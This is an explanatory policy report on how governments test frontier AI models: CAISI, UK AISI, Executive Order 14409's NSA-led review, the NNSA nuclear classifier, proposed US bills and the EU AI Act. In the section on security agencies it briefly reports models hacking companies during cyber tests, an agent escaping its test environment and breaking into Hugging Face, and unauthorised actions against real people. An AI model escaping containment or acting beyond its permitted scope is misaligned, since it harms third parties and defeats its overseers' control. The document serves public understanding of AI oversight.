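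UK AISI has a far larger budget than CAISI and more than three times as many staff. Published comparisons give different funding ratios but imply similar budgets for UK AISI. ABC News says CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says UK AISI has almost six times that funding, which implies a little under $90 million.

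The British institute has usually tested models before their public release, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. Developers have credited it with finding vulnerabilities in several recent models. Transformer noted that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed some vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since companies choose which findings to publish and whom to credit. The two institutes can also share research and tests under a memorandum of understanding.

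UK AISI publishes methods as well as findings. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). It also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Such work is a good reason to have a public institute, because better methods help every tester and no single company has much reason to pay for them.

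UK AISI stands out most for how well connected it is. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. Transformer reported that its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director had come from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. So although the institute is civilian, it has ties to the security services.

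Parts of this case may not apply in the United States. A British prime minister who wants the institute's advice followed can usually ensure it is. In Washington, several departments, the White House and Congress all have some say over AI policy, and Transformer doubts that copying the British model there would be feasible or effective.

### Relying on the goodwill of the companies

The British institute is also the clearest example of what can go wrong. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico reports summarised by Kelly, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model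 to the British testers twice in a month.

UK AISI had skilled staff, a large budget and a good relationship with both developers, but it still lost the chance to test the models before release because of a request from a government it had no say over. It could test them as a customer after release, but pre-release testing was the main thing it had to offer. CAISI is less exposed to this problem because the frontier developers it works with are American. However, a developer can decline to sign an agreement with it. Meta joined the 2023 promise but wasn't among the five developers that officials named in May 2026 as having agreements.

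Critics also worry that testers who need a company to invite them back may go easy on it, by leaving out an awkward test or softening the report. There's no public evidence that CAISI's staff have done this, but outsiders would struggle to notice if they had, because the reports are unpublished.

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that developers have selfish reasons to cooperate. A company can't otherwise find out whether its model can produce information that the government considers dangerous and keeps secret. Cooperating also helps the company politically. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the May agreements were a form of "political insurance" for companies that buy AI, because a supplier out of favour with the Commerce Department may become a risky choice. On that reasoning, suppliers have a strong motive to sign, but the arrangement also seems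 less voluntary.

A second reply is that the institute would lose access if it had regulatory powers. If a bad test result could lead to a ban, a developer's lawyers would want the company to hand over as little as possible.

If an engineer tells the testers about a hole in the company's own filter, the government might use that disclosure as grounds for a ban. CAISI has no powers itself, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which has many. In June 2026 the department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model at issue only days before it went offline. Transformer found little sign that their evaluation influenced the decision, but a developer may not care much which office in the department made it.

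### How an institute gets sidelined

The decisions of June 2026 also illustrate the other main objection, that an institute without a statute lasts only as long as the people in power find it useful. CAISI was the government's specialist on frontier models, yet it played only a minor role in the export controls and in the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI continued testing throughout, but nobody was legally required to consider its findings.

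By November the White House had also asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The institute could gain influence with the president and still lose its independence.

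The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop points out. CAISI's supporters want Congress to do so, and three proposals from 2026 would, each in a different way.

| Proposal | Where it stands | What CAISI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Before the Senate Commerce Committee since 26 February | Develop voluntary standards and best practices, assess AI systems and support red-teaming |
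| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved 29–0 by the House science committee in June | Test models under voluntary agreements, in classified settings where needed |
| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, with parts introduced as separate bills | Test models, and also license and oversee private auditors |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the most modest of the bills. It would have CAISI assess AI systems using information that is public or volunteered by companies, and CAISI's stated mission would be to help companies and agencies develop best practices. The bill describes a standards office that does some testing. H.R. 8516, another bill before Congress, also has a section on CAISI.

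The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte drafted with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most ambitious proposal. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. Private auditors would examine the large developers and report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft met opposition from most Democrats in Congress and many campaign groups because it would also override many state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the auditing part separately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

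### What the House bill would and wouldn't change

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, has advanced furthest. Its main provisions are in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee adopted the substitute with a few additions, such as work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research.

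The bill addresses the complaint that CAISI was sidelined by requiring the White House to include its director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and by letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In June 2026 this would have given CAISI a place in the discussions, but no one would have had to follow its advice. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so it would have done nothing to prevent CAISI's changes of director in 2026.

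To reassure developers, the bill exempts whatever they give CAISI from freedom of information requests. CAISI couldn't publish the information without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. It's unclear whether this protection covers what CAISI's own staff discover. A jailbreak they find is arguably not something the company "provided", even though they could find it only because the company provided the model. If the protection does cover such findings, the government might learn from a test that a model is dangerous and then be unable to use the result to regulate the company. Developers would cooperate more readily on those terms, but people who want testing to have consequences would find them hard to accept.

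Money is another weak point. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular appropriation but only a third more than it had in 2026 with the loan. CAISI would still have about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer gives a procedural reason, a House rule that caps new bills, in this case at $20 million. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money each year.

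The bill also does not provide the permanent home that its supporters want. It would expire five years after becoming law, and it invites the commerce secretary to study whether CAISI should move to another part of the department or become an agency of its own. Some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department entirely, either to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and supercomputers, or to the Defense or State Department. They worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth will sometimes conflict with testing for safety. A move might resolve that conflict, but the institute would then have to win developers' trust again.

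The British experience suggests that a statute would make only a moderate difference. UK AISI became influential without one because ministers paid for it and listened to it. A law can make an institute harder to close and easier to work for, but it can't make a president listen. Bullock expects that CAISI could do "a little bit more" of what it already does if the bill passed, which seems about right and would be a worthwhile gain.

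It is uncertain whether the bill will pass. The House Science Committee lists no action on it since the committee's own vote in June. In September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills in one sitting (Axios, 2024), including one to establish a similar centre, according to Tech Policy Press. That bill never became law. The current bills will lapse too unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

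## The case for testing led by security agencies

Some people would rather have the most serious tests run by the agencies that already deal with hacking and weapons. They think that the most important risks are cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that outsiders can't judge these risks because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Government scientists can't simply give their test questions to volunteers or companies, because the questions themselves could help someone build a bomb. The AI developer Anthropic has also described nuclear risks as challenging for a private company to evaluate alone, because the information is so sensitive.

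In May 2026 the national cyber director, a White House official, proposed a centre for evaluating new models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) thought this made a lot of sense, given what those agencies know about cybersecurity and AI, but didn't want them to control all the testing.

Security agencies may also be better at containing a test. In late July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A sealed government network would be a safer place to test a model that hacks well. However, government testers can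 make the same mistake. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by two models during its own July tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). It had deliberately given the models internet access, so stricter test design may fix the problem without a security agency.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role in testing AI models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks. The order was largely a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could fix them.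 Anthropic delayed the model's public release and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defence, so that they could start repairs before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic had improvised this head start for defenders, and the order made it government policy.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. In May, Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

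Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts three officials in charge of testing: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI). They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department, and had 60 days to set up a benchmark and a review.

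The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. That list doesn't include the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

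The review is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that release, and the public may get the model later, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release.

Trusted partners are organisations that the developer and the government jointly choose to receive a covered model early, in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, should get better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It created a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution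 of patches. The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for records about the programme.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority for a licence, but the order leaves intact the powers that other laws give each department and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, now regard the review as voluntary in name only. Even without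 that episode, a developer can't opt out of everything. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote on X that developers can decline the program but not the label.

The order provides a mandate and a time limit, but it leaves out much of what makes testing formal. It doesn't require testers to attack a model's safeguards, developers to fix the weaknesses found, or anyone to check the fixes. A benchmark of hacking skill measures what a model can do, but shows little about how easily a stranger could get past its filters. Officials could do proper red-teaming during the 30 days, but the order only gives them access to the model.

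### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official. The administration also confirmed to Reuters that the voluntary tests would measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models, but did not specify which metrics it would use or how it would report the results. The White House met with developers on 4 August and has kept the framework private.

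Most of what outsiders know about its contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Nolan give the fullest accounts. The table compares these accounts with the order, whose text is public.

| Question | In the order's text | Reported by unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
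| What about open-weight models, which anyone can download? | No mention | Left out |
| When should a developer submit a model? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When it is as close to release as possible |
| Who reviews it? | The NSA's director decides whether it is covered, but the order names no reviewer | Officials from several offices |
| How does the government protect it? | "Appropriate" rules on secrecy, security and use | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
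| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that developers and the government choose together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The limit on employees' access could apply to the developer's staff or to the government's. Nolan takes it to mean that a developer's staff couldn't freely use the model while the government reviewed it. That would be a serious restriction, because companies use unreleased models internally, and one such model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If the limit applies to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

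Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An early warning is therefore more useful for an American open-weight model than for a closed one. The government can still test open-weight models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit theirs to the NSA anyway. Nolan reports a separate fear among smaller developers that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

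Nolan's sources said the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described many conversations with developers but named none that had submitted a model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) found nothing in his remarks to show that the programme was fully running. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered.

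### The nuclear example

The best evidence that secret knowledge improves testing comes from an older project. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after America's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They and Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

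Both sides had information they couldn't share. The NNSA had to protect nuclear secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in four steps:

1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could work in real time.
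3. Starting from examples supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial conversations, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's verdicts were right, and Anthropic adjusted it and repeated the test.

The classifier did not require Anthropic to see the underlying secrets or the NNSA to see anyone's private chats. In preliminary tests, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

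These figures are good, but the test was small and easier than real life. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. Misses made up 3.8% of all the conversations and 5.2% of the weapons ones, so about 73% of the test conversations must have been about weapons. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If it were 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 27 harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80.

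Even a small rate of false alarms matters because most real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. Suppose one in a thousand is an attempt to build a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be false.

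Something like this did happen when Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East prompted questions about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A further check, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic hasn't published error rates for real traffic, so it's hard to say how much worse the classifier performs there than in the laboratory.

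The project supports the case for involving people with secret knowledge, since Anthropic couldn't have written the NNSA's list itself. It is less clear how much the list helped, because nobody compared the classifier with one that Anthropic's staff had built from public sources, and neither side has published what the NNSA's red-teamers got Claude to reveal. The project also needed no executive order and no role for the NSA, so it supports having each danger tested by the agency that understands it more strongly than it supports putting one intelligence agency in charge.

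Anthropic said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA, though none are required to. Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department and said it hoped to expand the relationship. The list also included the introduction of Claude at the Lawrence Livermore national laboratory, so the department that helped test Claude is also a customer for it.

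### Too much attention to hacking

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability, which is odd because the policy's supporters also worry about weapons. Suppose the successor to the hypothetical model Heron is mediocre at hacking but gives excellent advice on making a virus more contagious. It would fall below the order's threshold, so the order would give the government no reason to ask for 30 days with it.

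Defenders can reply that a test of hacking would probably catch most of the most capable general-purpose models, because these tend to be good at many things. It might still miss a model built specially for biology. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", so it may also be broader than the order.

Expertise is a bigger difficulty. Uren notes that biological and chemical weapons aren't really the NSA's field, and that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review a model. The order allows for this by telling the officials in charge to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". The NNSA could judge nuclear answers, and government biologists could judge biological ones. But someone would then have to organise specialists from several departments, as CAISI already does through the TRAINS Taskforce.

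Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order also leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. It seems reasonable for a national security order to leave these to others, provided they have the money and access to deal with them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but points out that a cyber benchmark for a single model won't measure the risks from many AI agents working together. Most model testing has this weakness, regardless of who runs it.

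### When the tester wants to use the model

The NSA has a conflict of interest that CAISI doesn't. It protects American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both. In August, Kosiba said "We want access to all the models" and promised that the NSA would make use of it. According to a New York Times report summarised by Defense One, the NSA was already experimenting with Mythos, testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

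The president also wants the agency to move fast. On 5 June, three days after signing the order, he replaced a Biden administration memorandum with a new one, NSPM-11. In it he told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The NSA therefore has to help decide which models deserve extra caution while also adopting them quickly.

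If the NSA's testers discovered that Heron's successor could break into a brand of router used worldwide, their colleagues in defence would want the manufacturer to fix the router and the developer to stop the model from helping strangers find such flaws. Their colleagues in foreign intelligence would rather leave the router unfixed and use the model to break into it. This conflict could distort the review, because the agency might exaggerate a danger to keep the model from the public for longer, or play it down to stay on good terms with a supplier. There is no public evidence that it has done either, and its reported use of Mythos came through a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

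The NSA's work breaking into networks gives it a conflict of interest, but also the skill to test models. People who do this work are good judges of whether a model could do it, and a tester without that experience might miss the danger. The order also requires appropriate limits on how the government uses the models it receives. These limits could forbid intelligence staff from using a model submitted for testing, but outsiders can't check whether they include such a ban. GOLD EAGLE gives the government a way to get flaws repaired, and the order made the Treasury responsible for setting it up. Kosiba gave an assurance that humans would check the NSA's use of AI for compliance with the law. That is welcome, but an agency that obeys surveillance law could still be biased when it judges models.

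The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

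This would probably improve the tests, but the centres are much more independent of the developers than of the government. They already work with the agencies whose judgement they would check, and the Defense Department would choose them. The proposal also wouldn't stop the NSA from using what it learned.

Some politicians want a civilian agency to do this work instead. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, told Nolan's readers that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Hickok adds that hardly any other country would rely on the NSA to vouch for the AI systems it uses. That would be a problem for companies that sell abroad, though a developer could also ask a civilian body to test its model.

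### Doing CAISI's work again

CAISI already tests unreleased models under its agreements with developers, so the new review could repeat its work. Commerce officials and national security aides have also already clashed. According to a Washington Post report cited by Uren, CAISI removed its announcement of new agreements in May because of "sensitivity" from the White House, and a source compared the dispute to a "knife fight".

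Some repetition is useful because different testers try different attacks, and the NSA presumably knows things about foreign hackers that CAISI's staff don't. But each extra team takes up the developer's time, and more copies of an unreleased model mean more chances for someone to steal it. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing with evaluators from other agencies, so the NSA could contribute what it knows without running a separate programme.

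It's also doubtful that all the agencies in charge can do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published two weeks after the order, reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA had escaped the worst cuts, but a political purge in 2025 had removed some of its leaders. The Treasury understands threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks. The order provides no money for testing. CAISI is small too, but it had already been testing models for some time.

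### Whether 30 days is enough

A team with its tools ready could learn a good deal about a model's hacking skills in thirty days. That period includes about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. It is also much longer than the week or so that outside evaluators had with some of Anthropic's models.

In the nuclear project, the NNSA spent a year red-teaming Claude before work on the safeguards began, about twelve times the 30-day maximum the order sets for a review. Much of that work only has to be done once, because testers can reuse a list of warning signs on the next model. But a security agency that is new to AI, or that faces a new kind of danger, won't have such a list when the review begins.

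Repairing weaknesses within the 30 days is the harder part. If the framework does ask for models that are almost ready for release, the testers will see something close to the final product, which makes their findings more relevant. But a developer that learns of a serious weakness on day 25 has five days to fix it, and the testers have even less time to attack the new version. The Brennan Center also expects arguments, since officials and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is or how to repair it. Approaching the government early could help, because the order lets developers ask about models still under development. However, the order doesn't explain how officials would judge an unfinished model, or whether time spent on it would count towards the 30 days.

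The order also has no rule for a review that isn't finished in time. De Mooy wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also pressure testers to finish before they were sure. As the order stands, a developer could apparently release the model on day 31 regardless of what the testers had found, though few companies would feel safe doing so after what happened to Anthropic in June.

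## The case for testing required by law

Some people think testing isn't oversight if the developer can decline it, delay it or ignore the results. Under CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409, a company decides whether to submit a model, when to submit it and what to do about the findings. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites, senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to make testing compulsory. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

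The government could test models itself before release, require tests before it buys them, or make developers hire private testers that it licenses and supervises.

### Tests before the government buys

Purchasing rules are the mildest option, and a president could impose them without a new statute. MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, proposed such rules in a July 2024 memo for the incoming administration. Independent parties would red-team high-risk AI systems before federal agencies acquire them and while the agencies use them. Agencies such as NIST would write the standards, which would also cover contractors. MITRE wanted the tests to include the people who work with a system and its suppliers, which a test of the model alone would miss.

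The memo deliberately omits funding. Sellers would probably pay for the tests and add the cost to their prices. An agency that disliked the results could refuse to buy, but the developer could still sell the same model to everyone else, so the rule would matter only to companies that want federal business. MITRE also has an interest, since one of its centres is among the assessors the Federation of American Scientists suggests.

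### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The programme's red teams would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors".

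Anyone who released a covered system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require the system to pass the tests, or even require the tests to finish before release. A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for, so it could receive a report that its model is dangerous and release the model the same day.

This seems to be deliberate. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data, and the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including standards and licensing requirements based on the test results. It makes sense to collect evidence before choosing a pass mark, though dangerous models could go on sale in the meantime. The bill provides no money and charges developers no fees, so Congress would have to fund the programme separately.

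Some of the definitions would cause problems. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which could describe a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for one. The computing threshold could become too narrow. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, more of the dangerous models could fall below it, and the secretary could change it only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

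### Bills that could stop a release

Later proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and a check before public release would come too late to prevent that. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. But most of these measures would take effect only after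 18 months, which is a long time for a technology that changes this fast.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and rely on independent organisations for testing. The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also use independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards.

Senators were negotiating a similar bill in September. Their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three December proposals, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place.

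### Private testers with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act grew out of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's joint draft. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), is a detailed plan for accredited private testing.

The proposal would put developers in three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would also need an independent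 verification organisation to assess whether following the framework would make the risk acceptable.

The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, but each developer would hire its own and presumably pay for it. A verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The risk of losing its licence would discourage this, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Having the department assign verifiers to developers would address the problem more directly.

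If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

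Verifiers might not have to red-team the model themselves. The bill's summary gives them access to a developer's unredacted materials, records and assessments, but includes no such duty. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about an earlier version of the bill, calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". That description would be accurate only if the bill required verifiers to test the model.

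In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the whole process of developing and deploying frontier models in ways that outsiders can audit.

### Europe's power to evaluate

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold.

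Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can evaluate a model itself to check compliance when a developer's documents are inconclusive, or to investigate a risk to the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself grounds for a fine.

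Developers pay for the routine tests, while public money covers the cost when the office intervenes. The office has no duty to test every model, and developers don't need its approval before a launch. Its power is still much firmer than that of UK AISI, which depends on developers' goodwill. But it doesn't cover every model yet, because developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

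| Proposal or law | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's purchasing rule | Proposed in 2024 | Independent parties | The agency doesn't buy |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted | Energy Department | A report to the developer, which can still release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary blocks the release |
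| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Schiff, not enacted | Independent organisations | No licence, so no release |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July version sent to House committees, since revised | Licensed private organisations | In the July version, suspension if the risk is imminent |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines |

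None of the American bills is close to becoming law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump opposes federal AI regulation.

### What the government did without a law

The government stopped two models in June 2026 without any of these powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its power to control exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently told the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, perhaps because it couldn't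 reliably tell which customers were foreign. Both models came back on 1 July.

Official testing had little to do with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The classified process in the president's order didn't exist yet, and CAISI's work on the model seems to have had little influence. No public rule defined how serious a weakness had to be to justify a withdrawal, or what Anthropic had to prove to get its models back.

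Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

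Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in the October article for Lawfare, a legal affairs site, and made the same argument earlier for the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that a president can take such action in secret and could use it to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

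The administration describes its system as voluntary. It can point to the disclaimer about licences in the president's order and to OpenAI's agreement to a request. The administration's allies deny that the quarrel with the Pentagon had anything to do with the export controls. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the official account some support. It argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing scheme without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

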